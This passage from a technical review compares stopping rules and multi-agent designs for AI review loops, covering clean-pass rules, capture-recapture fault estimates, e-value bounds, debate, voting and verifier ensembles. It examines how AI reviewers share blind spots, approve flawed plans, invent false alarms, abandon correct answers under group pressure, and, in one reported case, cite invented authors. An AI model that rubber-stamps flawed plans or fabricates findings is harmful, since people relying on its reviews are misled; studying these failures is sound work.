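Requiring five clean passes in a row also causes more false alarms. If the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, the proof gets through five passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But an objection leads to a revision rather than rejection, so a sound proof gets more chances. It would need about seven passes on average to get five clean ones in a row, as long as the revisions introduced no errors.

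Allowing more passes also gives a flawed proof more chances to be accepted. If the generator never removes the flaw and the loop allows 100 passes, the chance of five clean passes in a row at some point rises from 0.24% to about 15%. The loop therefore still needs a cap on the number of passes.

The calculation also leaves out shared blind spots, like the one that misled all ten reviewers of the OpenSSL claim. If the model can't detect 5% of flaws, five passes miss 5.2% of all flaws instead of 0.24%, and more passes can't bring this below 5%. A small experiment by Calboreanu suggests such blind spots exist. Models from four companies each reviewed a set of four short files three times, looking for five planted faults. Grok 4.3 missed an outdated reference in all three runs, though the other models found it every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a mismatch between files in one run of three. Another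 pass by Claude would probably have caught the mismatch, but it seems only a different reviewer would have caught the reference Grok missed.

### Text and scores that stop changing

Another rule ends the loop when revision no longer changes much. Shrivastava turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between consecutive drafts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

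Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so drafts with the same meaning should have a distance near 0. The loop stopped when the distance was below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

To compare this rule with others, Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each of the 60 questions, then applied every rule to the same drafts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, criticized and scored the drafts.

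| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | | |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | same | none |
| Text stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule: approval, stable text or no gain in score | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

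The similarity rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a single round saved 86% and did no worse than six rounds, so the rule mainly cut out rounds that were not helping. The full rule stopped sooner than the similarity rule but took far more computation, because it needed a new quality score in every round. The test used short factual questions that could often be answered in one draft, and a long procedure may leave more room for improvement.

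Choosing the best round for each question beat every other rule, but no one could use this rule in practice because the scoring model had the correct answers. The gain of 0.115 is probably also too high, because when scores vary at random, the highest of six will be above the average even if the drafts are equally good. Shrivastava acknowledges that the scores are noisy but treats the whole gain as room for improvement.

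A more basic problem for safety reviews is that similarity between drafts doesn't measure whether a procedure is safe. Changing the pump procedure's torque from 145 to 45 newton-metres would barely change its embedding, but could prevent an accident. A procedure could also stay the same in every round while still missing a step for venting the casing.

*AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to review and revise proposals for using the Hubble Space Telescope. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if the similarity between two drafts is above 0.90 and the score has changed by less than one point. The researchers required both conditions because the generator sometimes responded to criticism with trivial edits, and because a score can stay the same by chance.

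The reviewer accepted about 33% of the proposals at first, 99% after one revision, and less than one percentage point more after a second. This small gain would be a stronger reason to stop if the reviewer had not been lenient and had not guided the revisions with its own comments. In a separate test, the researchers made bad proposals by deleting and shuffling sentences in good ones and replacing precise details with vague words. A single reviewer, as used in the loop, rejected only 58% of them. Adding a second reviewer and two further checks lowered the rejection rate to 47%. The average quality score also fell by about a point during the revision that raised acceptance to 99%.

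### No new findings and no remaining faults

All the rules so far end the loop when nothing new happens. Statistical methods can estimate how likely something new is to happen if the loop continues, which is different from estimating whether faults remain.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of decisions that agents face repeatedly, uses the rule of three. If *n* independent cases in a row bring nothing new, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3/*n* of future cases will bring anything new. Getting that share below 2% takes 150 cases. The rule assumes *n* is fixed in advance, so the 95% is only approximate for a loop that checks after every case.

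The shortcut is too rough for small numbers, but the exact formula behind it, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 45% for five cases. So five clean passes can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a 45% chance that the next pass will report a fault. The Olympiad pipeline relied on its verifier being good, and five clean passes alone would not have shown that it was.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose a measure for software testing that also uses faults already found:

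chance that the next report reveals a new fault ≈ *s* ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of reports from users and *s* is the number of faults that appear in only one report. If 100 reports include three such faults, the estimate is 3%. The idea is that if many faults have been seen only once, users have probably narrowly missed many others.

They describe the estimate as an upper bound, but this is true only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. They tested the method only on simulated data.

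When the reports come from users, the formula estimates how often people will run into an unknown fault, but when they come from AI reviewers, it estimates how often the next AI reviewer will report something new. If no reviewer recognises trapped pressure as a hazard, the estimate can fall to zero even though a fitter who follows the procedure would still be exposed to it.

### Estimating the faults that everyone missed

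Capture-recapture estimates how many faults nobody has reported. The method comes from wildlife biology. In an example from Geer (2015), researchers estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the frogs.

Two reviewers' lists of faults can take the place of the two catches. Engineers have used the method for software inspections since 1992, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) recount in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They give a version called Chapman's formula:

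*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

*N* is the estimated total number of faults, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two reviewers found, and *m* is the number that both found. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10.

| Faults in common | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 10 |

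In the top row, the second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12 faults, or two thirds. If that reviewer finds two thirds of all faults, the 10 on its list imply a total of about 15. The loop in the top row could stop there, but the one in the bottom row should continue, even though its two reviewers together found more faults.

The formula assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether the other has found it. AI reviewers running on the same model break this assumption. They tend to notice the same obvious faults, which increases the overlap, and to miss the same obscure ones, which never enter the calculation.

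Results from Song's (2026) *More Rounds, More Noise* give an idea of the size of this error. The study reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the earlier study of review in fresh sessions. The first review found an average of 2.67 of the five errors in each artifact, and a second, separate review on the same model brought the total to 3.10. If the second review found as many errors as the first, each found about 80 of the 150, with 67 in common. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 96, which would leave only two or three errors beyond the 93 that the two reviews had found. By Song's count, 57 were left. The automatic matching rule may have missed some correct reports, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

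Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found the same weakness when estimating how many actions an AI agent had taken from incomplete logs. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised this to 269 of 277 runs. For plan review, this suggests pairing a language model with a simulator or a person instead of running the model twice. Theodoro also warns that a bad estimate can't be recognized from the estimate itself, so someone has to judge from the design whether the sources fail together.

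False alarms instead raise the estimate. Suppose the two reviewers with eight faults in common also report four imaginary faults each, all different. The formula now gives 17 × 15 ÷ 9 − 1, or about 27 faults instead of 15. Takamatsu and colleagues show that when one list is complete and correct, this error depends only on the precision of the other list. If that list has 81.8% precision, the estimate is 1.22 times the true number (1 ÷ 0.818), however many true items the list misses.

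Reviews by language models may have both problems at once. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scanned the same JavaScript code for security flaws. When a model's finding matched one from a conventional scanner, it usually turned up again in later runs. Of the models' 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs. Some of those 80 may have been real flaws, but if most were not, the stable findings would make the estimate too low and the unstable ones would make it too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

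The formula can also give a reassuring estimate from almost no data. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a review in which one reviewer found no faults and the other found 12. The result is 1 × 13 ÷ 1 − 1 = 12, which implies that the second reviewer found every fault, but there is no evidence for that when the first reviewer's list is empty.

Despite these difficulties, researchers have started to use capture-recapture with AI reviewers. Theodoro cites VSAT, a 2026 system by Hirashima that estimates how complete an AI security audit of a web application is. It examines the application in several ways, called "lenses", and treats each as a separate capture. Different lenses should overlap less than identical reviews, but they may still share blind spots if one model applies them all. Theodoro also mentions an attempt to use several AI judges to count labelling errors in data. The intervals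 were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

### Bounding the chance of a false approval

Before the loop begins, the remaining approach sets a limit on the chance of error. POPPER does this for scientific claims (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*). Its agents work out what should be true if a claim is correct, then test those consequences on data. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the effect does not exist.

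Running tests until one succeeds would be a bad rule. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the claim is false. One standard conversion is

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The program multiplies the e-values together and accepts the claim when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of error. The probability that a false claim ever reaches that level is at most α, however many tests the agents run. With α at 10%, the product has to reach 10. Two tests with p-values of 0.04 and 0.01 give 2.5 × 5 = 12.5, so the loop can stop. A weak result with a p-value of 0.5 would have lowered the product by multiplying it by 0.7.

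Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER in six fields, including biology and economics. They report that it kept errors within the limit and matched human scientists on complex biological claims in about a tenth of the time. The limit still depends on the agents' choice of tests. If a language model picks an effect that could exist even when the claim is false, a strong result provides little evidence for the claim.

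A review loop could use the same method if its designer knew how often the reviewer was wrong. Suppose trials on plans of known quality show that the reviewer passes 90% of fit plans and 30% of unfit ones. A clean pass is three times as likely for a fit plan as for an unfit one, so it multiplies the evidence that the plan is fit by 3. A reported fault is seven times as likely for an unfit plan, so it divides the evidence by 7. To approve at most 5% of unfit plans, the loop would run until the product reached at least 20. Three clean passes are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the reviewer reports a fault first and nobody changes the plan, it takes five clean passes to reach 20.

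Unlike waiting for five clean passes in a row, this rule limits the chance of error however long the loop runs. But a revision creates a new plan, and evidence about the old one no longer applies. If the count restarts for each version and the generator produces five unfit versions, the chance of approving one of them could be as high as 25%. The designer could allow each version only a 1% chance of error, which would require five clean passes.

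This limit also fails when the reviewer has blind spots. If the reviewer can't detect the flaw in 5% of unfit plans, requiring three clean passes still lets through at least 7.6% of all unfit plans. POPPER is less exposed to this problem because its evidence comes from data, not from a model's opinion of a text.

### When further rounds do harm

A review loop that runs too long can leave its user worse off than a single review would. Song tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review each artifact a second time under three conditions. Each artifact contained five planted errors. Nobody corrected the artifacts between the two reviews, so the experiment shows the effect of repeated reviewing alone. Each row gives the combined results per artifact.

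| Reviews | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 30% | 0.376 |
| Second review with the reviewer's earlier questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 20% | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20% | 0.303 |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 17% | 0.263 |

Each second review found a few more real errors but also reported many more false ones. Precision here also counts repeated reports of the same error as mistakes, which penalizes a second review done from scratch. Without those repeats, that review's precision would be 24%, still below the 34% for one review.

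Song argues that a reviewer looking for new errors invents some once the easy ones are gone. That may be true when the reviewer knows about the earlier round, but the review from scratch produced the most false alarms without that knowledge. A simpler explanation for that case is that each review contains its own mistakes, and combining the two lists keeps most of them. When the second reviewer had the author's answers, it sometimes criticised the answers instead of the artifact, and telling it not to helped only slightly.

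Song concludes that one round of review is best, based on the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A second review from scratch found one more error for about every ten extra false alarms. A maintenance planner might accept that tradeoff, but a generator that edits the procedure in response to every report would make about ten needless changes for each additional error it fixed.

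Evidence that a second look helps can also be weaker than it seems. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested repeated AI code review on eight cases with planted defects. Two comparisons looked statistically significant when the analysis treated every repeat as independent, but grouping the repeats by case raised the p-values from 0.017 and 0.019 to 0.0625 and 0.109. The apparent gain from looking twice came entirely from one case. In first rounds with the same setup, two groups found the planted defects in 15 and 20 of 24 reviews, so chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

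Repeated revision can make work worse. GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell with each round of unaided self-correction, and some of PRISM's laboratory plans got worse over three rounds. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, repeatedly asked a language model to improve code, using four prompting strategies, and examined 400 samples from 40 rounds. After five iterations, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

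Those rounds were general requests for improvement, not responses to a reviewer's list of specific faults, so a well-run review loop may do better. But the result shows why people should not automatically use the latest version. A program can keep every version, repeat the external checks after each edit and return to an earlier version if a revision fails them.

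## How these designs compare with debate, voting and ensembles of verifiers

The table sets the main review loops from the earlier sections side by side.

| Case | What is checked | What the reviewer sees | May the reviewer edit? | External check | Who decides | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemTriage | Synthesis plan | Plan and local records | No | No | A fixed rule applied to the models' ledgers | A failed success criterion, or the last of up to three model calls |
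| PRISM, planning | Laboratory procedure in English | The plan, sometimes with the required values | Only with open-ended prompts | No | Reviewer | No reported faults, or three rounds |
| PRISM, simulation | Robot commands | Shapes and positions of the machines | No | Simulator | Simulator | A run without an error |
| Plant recovery | Changes to valves, pumps and setpoints | The plant's simulated response | No | Simulator and fixed rules | Fixed rules | A passing proposal, or five failed attempts |
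| Household judge and planner | List of robot actions | Goal and actions as text | No | No | Reviewer | No objections, or five rounds |
| NASA red team | The robot's model of the world | The model and lists drawn from it | No | No | A person and a chatbot | The team judges the remaining factors negligible |
| STPA tool | Hazard analysis | Entries in fixed slots | No | Form only | Engineer | Full slots and no errors of form, or an engineer's override |
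| Adversarial Review | Code, or a plan for code | The artifact; the critic also sees the review | No | No | Reviewer and critic | A clean first review that the critic accepts at once |
| Refute-or-Promote | Claim of a defect | The claim, without the earlier discussion | No | A run of the software | Human operator | A refutation, or a passed test and a final critic |
| Olympiad pipeline | Mathematical proof | The proof | No | No | Reviewer | Five clean passes, or repeated serious problems |

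In nearly every design, the reviewer reports faults and another agent makes the changes. The exception is PRISM with open-ended prompts, where Hsu and colleagues gave both jobs to one agent. Separating the jobs leaves a record of each objection, which a critic or a person can check before anyone acts on it.

The cases differ most in what makes the final decision. In the plant recovery system and PRISM's simulation stage, a program tests the plan, and a plan that fails goes back even if the agents judge it sound. Zhang and colleagues' ChemTriage also ends with a program, but that program only combines the models' opinions. Hariharan and colleagues' household loop and Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review end when the models stop objecting.

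These loops check an existing artifact for problems, except for Refute-or-Promote, which judges one claim at a time. Most research on groups of language models instead studies how several agents can find the one right answer to a question. Debate, voting and ensembles of verifiers come from that research.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise very capable AI systems. Two agents argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Du and colleagues introduced a version without a judge in 2023, and reported that it improved reasoning:

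1. Each agent answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and then answers again.
3. After a set number of rounds, the most common answer wins.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested this procedure with ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. It compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

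| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

The scores have standard errors of up to about four points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence on their own. But agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it, as would be the case for the only reviewer to notice trapped pressure in a pump procedure. Promising a payoff for correct answers did not solve the problem. All three models are small and old, and stronger ones may be less likely to abandon right answers.

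Zhang and colleagues suspect that similar pressure affected ChemConsensus, which gave firm verdicts on most plans with a missing fact. They propose a test that keeps the records and the agents' first opinions fixed and varies only how much the other agents agree.

Debate has done better at finding errors. In the Oak Ridge study of work orders, agents that debated which hazards applied to a job did better than a single prompt. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models decide whether an answer from GPT-4 contained a mistake. They compared three forms of debate:

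- Competitive: each agent defends an assigned verdict and tries to persuade a judge.
- Consensus-seeking: the agents revise their verdicts until they agree.
- Collaborative: each agent adds evidence that the other missed, accepts good points and looks for weaknesses in its own case. A program checks that quotations match the text.

The scores below use F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every mistake:

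F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

| Debaters (the first model also judges) | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

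Collaborative debate beat the stronger model in three of the four pairings. It also beat repeated sampling of either GPT-4o-mini or Llama with a similar number of tokens, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Human reviewers still scored much higher, averaging 89.4.

Competitive debate was the worst option every time, and a little probability theory suggests why. A rational judge would update on each message like this:

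new log-odds of a mistake = old log-odds + log(*P*(message if there is a mistake) ÷ *P*(message if there is none))

An agent whose only aim is to win will argue just as confidently whether or not a mistake exists. A confident argument is then equally probable in both cases, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is zero and the judge learns nothing. A real judge may do worse, because a confident argument can mislead it. The same applies to a red-team agent told to make a plan fail, whose objection is evidence of a flaw only if it includes something that would be hard to produce for a sound plan, such as a line from the manual or a failed simulation.

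F2 also gives false alarms less weight than missed mistakes. Chen and colleagues' F1 and F2 scores together imply that, in one fact-checking run, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama found about 94% of the mistakes, but more than a third of its alarms were false. The procedure skips the debate when both models give the same first verdict, which saves money but means they never discuss a mistake that both missed.

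### Voting

Voting leaves out the discussion. Several agents answer separately, and a program counts the answers. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, voting before each debate raised accuracy in one case and lowered it in another. Three copies of Llama scored 87.6% on school mathematics, compared with 76.4% for one copy. But on the exam questions, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, while a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas, in which the weaker Llamas could outvote the better model, scored only 65.0%.

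Adding more models to a vote does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because someone choosing a single model in advance might not have picked the best one. Even so, a wrong answer can win the vote when many models make the same mistake.

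### Ensembles of verifiers

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, count judgements of the answers instead of the answers themselves:

1. A generator writes several candidate answers, 16 in the main tests.
2. Each verifier asks one narrow question about each candidate, such as whether the logic is sound, and approves or rejects it.
3. A program returns the candidate with the most approvals.

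One study built 20 verifiers from two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and chose the most useful ones for each subject. On competition mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.7% with a single answer, 59.0% with a vote among 16 answers and 66.0% with the verifiers. With 256 candidates, the verifiers reached 69%, while voting levelled off at about 61%.

Across eight generators and four subjects, the verifiers beat voting in 25 of 32 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. They never beat voting when GPT-4o, the highest-scoring generator, wrote the answers, perhaps because both models used for the verifiers were weaker than GPT-4o. They still improved on a single answer from GPT-4o in three of the four subjects.

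The method needs many model calls. With 16 candidate answers and five verifiers, it takes 16 calls to write the answers and 80 to check them. Lifshitz and colleagues found that it did worse than voting when few calls were allowed, because checking used up calls that could have produced more candidates.

In one of their examples, five verifiers checked a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The one responsible for unit conversions approved it because the problem had no units to convert, so its approval meant only that the solution had no unit-conversion errors. A second verifier, which had to answer without working through the steps, also approved it. The other three found the mistake, so the majority was right.

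### Why a plan needs a list of faults

Voting works when two agents can give the same answer. Two agents that each write a pump procedure will almost never produce the same text, so there are no matching answers to count. A program could instead choose the best of several procedures, but this becomes much less useful as the number of possible faults grows.

Suppose a draft gets each important detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others. With ten details, 35% of drafts have no faults, and at least one of 16 drafts is almost certain to have none. With 50 details, only about 0.5% of drafts have no faults, and the chance of finding one among 16 falls to 8%. A draft with 50 details contains five faults on average. If a reviewer finds four of every five faults and the repairs are correct, an average of one remains. The review loop can keep the 45 sound details and work on the rest,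 whereas selection has to accept or reject the whole draft.

Adding up approvals also hides how serious a fault is. Nine of ten verifiers could approve a procedure that would scald the fitter, because only the tenth checked the pressure. For safety, one well-founded objection should be enough to stop the plan. In ChemTriage, a single contradicted requirement leads to rejection.

For the same reason, reviewers' reports of faults should not go to a majority vote. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a missing vent step, and their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 83% of the time. Three or more will notice it only 16% of the time, so a majority rule would usually discard the finding. However, keeping every finding also keeps every reviewer's false alarms, so someone or something has to check each finding.

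Debate and voting fit that later stage better because whether a particular fault is real has one answer, much like the questions in the experiments above. The reviewer and critic in Adversarial Review already hold a small debate of this kind, and its revised rules, like Chen and colleagues' collaborative version, call for evidence from the text.

### What "separate" has to mean

A designer can separate a reviewer from the generator by giving it a fresh session, a different role, a different model or different evidence.

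A fresh session is the cheapest of these, but it helped only a little in Song's experiment. The F1 score for fresh sessions also varied a lot, from 37.2% in the first of three runs to 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. The comparison is harder to interpret because the reviews were in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the sessions that had produced the artifacts.

One comparison avoids the language problem because both groups of fresh reviewers wrote in English. One group saw only the artifact, and the other also saw the request that had led to it. Reviewers who saw the request scored 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the request did not seem to help these reviewers, but it may help a plan reviewer, which needs the job description to judge whether a step is missing.

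Giving a reviewer a different role changes what it looks for. When Song's own paper was checked this way, one fresh session reported 15 errors in the draft, mainly in its numbers and structure, but did not question whether the cited authors were real. A later session, which concentrated on the references, found that seven of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names and that three works cited in the text were missing from the list. This is only one case, but tests by Lifshitz and colleagues are consistent with it. A varied set of verifiers beat repeated use of the best single verifier in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three points or less. However, a role has to involve a different question. In tests of MARS, giving reviewers personalities mostly lowered accuracy.

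Different models' errors are less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After allowing for factors such as accuracy, having the same developer raised the agreement by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. Using models from different developers therefore removes only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement may be on correct answers that were marked wrong, since both sets draw on MMLU, which is known to contain some wrong reference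 answers.

The study also shows how shared errors lead to false approvals. When one model marked another's answers without an answer key, it gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. As a result, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also marked down more accurate models when they were right and it was wrong. In a plan review, this kind of error would hold up a sound plan unnecessarily.

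In Chen and colleagues' results, a perfect judge that always sided with whichever of two models was right would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. These results look more hopeful because they measure how often at least one of two models is right, whereas the other study measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. One model can often be right where the other is wrong, even if they tend to agree when both are wrong. A second model's disagreement is therefore useful, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The ten agents that endorsed the false OpenSSL claim are an extreme example of agreement on a wrong answer.

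Separation is probably strongest when the checker uses different evidence from the generator. In *Talk Less, Verify More* (Sun, Cai and Kok, 2026), a small model, CodeLlama 7B, wrote programs to solve school mathematics problems and revised them after feedback. With ordinary criticism from GPT-3.5, 29% of the programs gave the right answer. When GPT-3.5 instead translated each program back into a question and judged whether it matched the original, accuracy fell to 22%. When CodeLlama received the result of running its program, accuracy rose to 41%. On database queries, both methods helped a little. These models are old and weak, and a modern reviewer would judge meaning much better, but running the program gave CodeLlama information that neither model could reliably work out by reading.

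### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Agents can also combine their answers into a new one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged several models in layers, where each model receives all the answers from the previous layer. Their mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

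In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain came from using different models. In one mixture of six models, they replaced the models' answers with six answers from the best model, and didn't change the model that combined them.

| Source of the answers | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Best model, one answer | 53.1 |
| Six different models, combined | 59.1 |
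| Best model, six answers combined | 65.7 |

Mixing different models helped, but running the best model repeatedly helped about twice as much. The other five models scored only 25.4 to 43.9 on their own, so including them lowered the average quality of the outputs the combining model received.

Li and colleagues then measured the effects of quality and variety over about 70 combinations in each of three subjects, using the equation

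score = α × quality + β × variety + γ

Raising the average quality of the answers by one standard deviation added 2.6 to 4.7 points, and raising their variety by the same amount added 1.4 to 2.8. Variety helps, but adding much weaker models to get it will usually do more harm than good. In a later test that started with 30 answers from one model, adding a second model of similar strength raised accuracy by about two points, and adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5.

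These experiments were about writing answers, and reviewing may be different. A weak model's poor answer can spoil a combined text, but a weak reviewer's false alarm does less damage if a critic or a test removes it. The weak reviewer might also notice a fault that the strong one misses, though none of these studies measured this.

Another reason to use several models is to get nearly the same quality for less money. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs*, trained a controller that criticises each draft and then either stops or chooses a model to revise it. On seven reasoning benchmarks, it closed much of the gap to the strongest model while using that model for fewer than 25% of its calls. The training rewards depend on knowing which answers are correct, so the method would need a substitute for known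 answers before it could learn to review plans.

### When more agents help

The results for and against more agents often come from different tasks, or from different conditions within the same study.

| More agents helped | More agents did not help | What may explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative debate beat the stronger model in three of four pairings (Chen and colleagues) | Debate lowered accuracy on everyday knowledge in all ten groups (Wynn and colleagues) | Whether the agents have evidence to point to |
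| Verifiers beat voting in 25 of 32 comparisons (Lifshitz and colleagues) | They never did so for answers by GPT-4o (same study) | How strong the verifiers are compared with the generator |
| Six mixed models beat one answer from the best model (Li and colleagues) | Six answers from the best model beat the mixture (same study) | How far the other models lag behind the best |
| Adversarial Review solved more programming tasks than one agent (Qiu and Gill) | ChemConsensus was less accurate than one reviewer (Zhang and colleagues) | What happens to an objection after an agent raises it |

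Chen and colleagues' scores for each task support the explanation in the first row. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama checked facts against supplied evidence, collaborative debate beat the better of the two by 2.8 or 4.2 points, depending on which model judged. When they had to use general knowledge to decide whether a question was answerable, debate scored 1.0 point higher or 1.6 points lower. Debate can settle a dispute when one agent can quote the evidence that proves its point, but otherwise the agents can only compare how convincing their arguments sound.

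Debaters can settle a dispute over the torque in a pump procedure by checking the manual, which gives the number. More discussion is unlikely to settle a dispute over whether the site's records have left out a hazard. An agent with access to the equipment drawing, or a person who can go and look at the pump, would help more than another debater.

Task length may also matter. A single agent can check a short procedure all at once, so dividing the work mainly adds chances for miscommunication between agents. PRISM's results roughly fit this pattern, since dividing the planning seemed to help with the long Cell Painting procedure but did not clearly help with the short PCR one.
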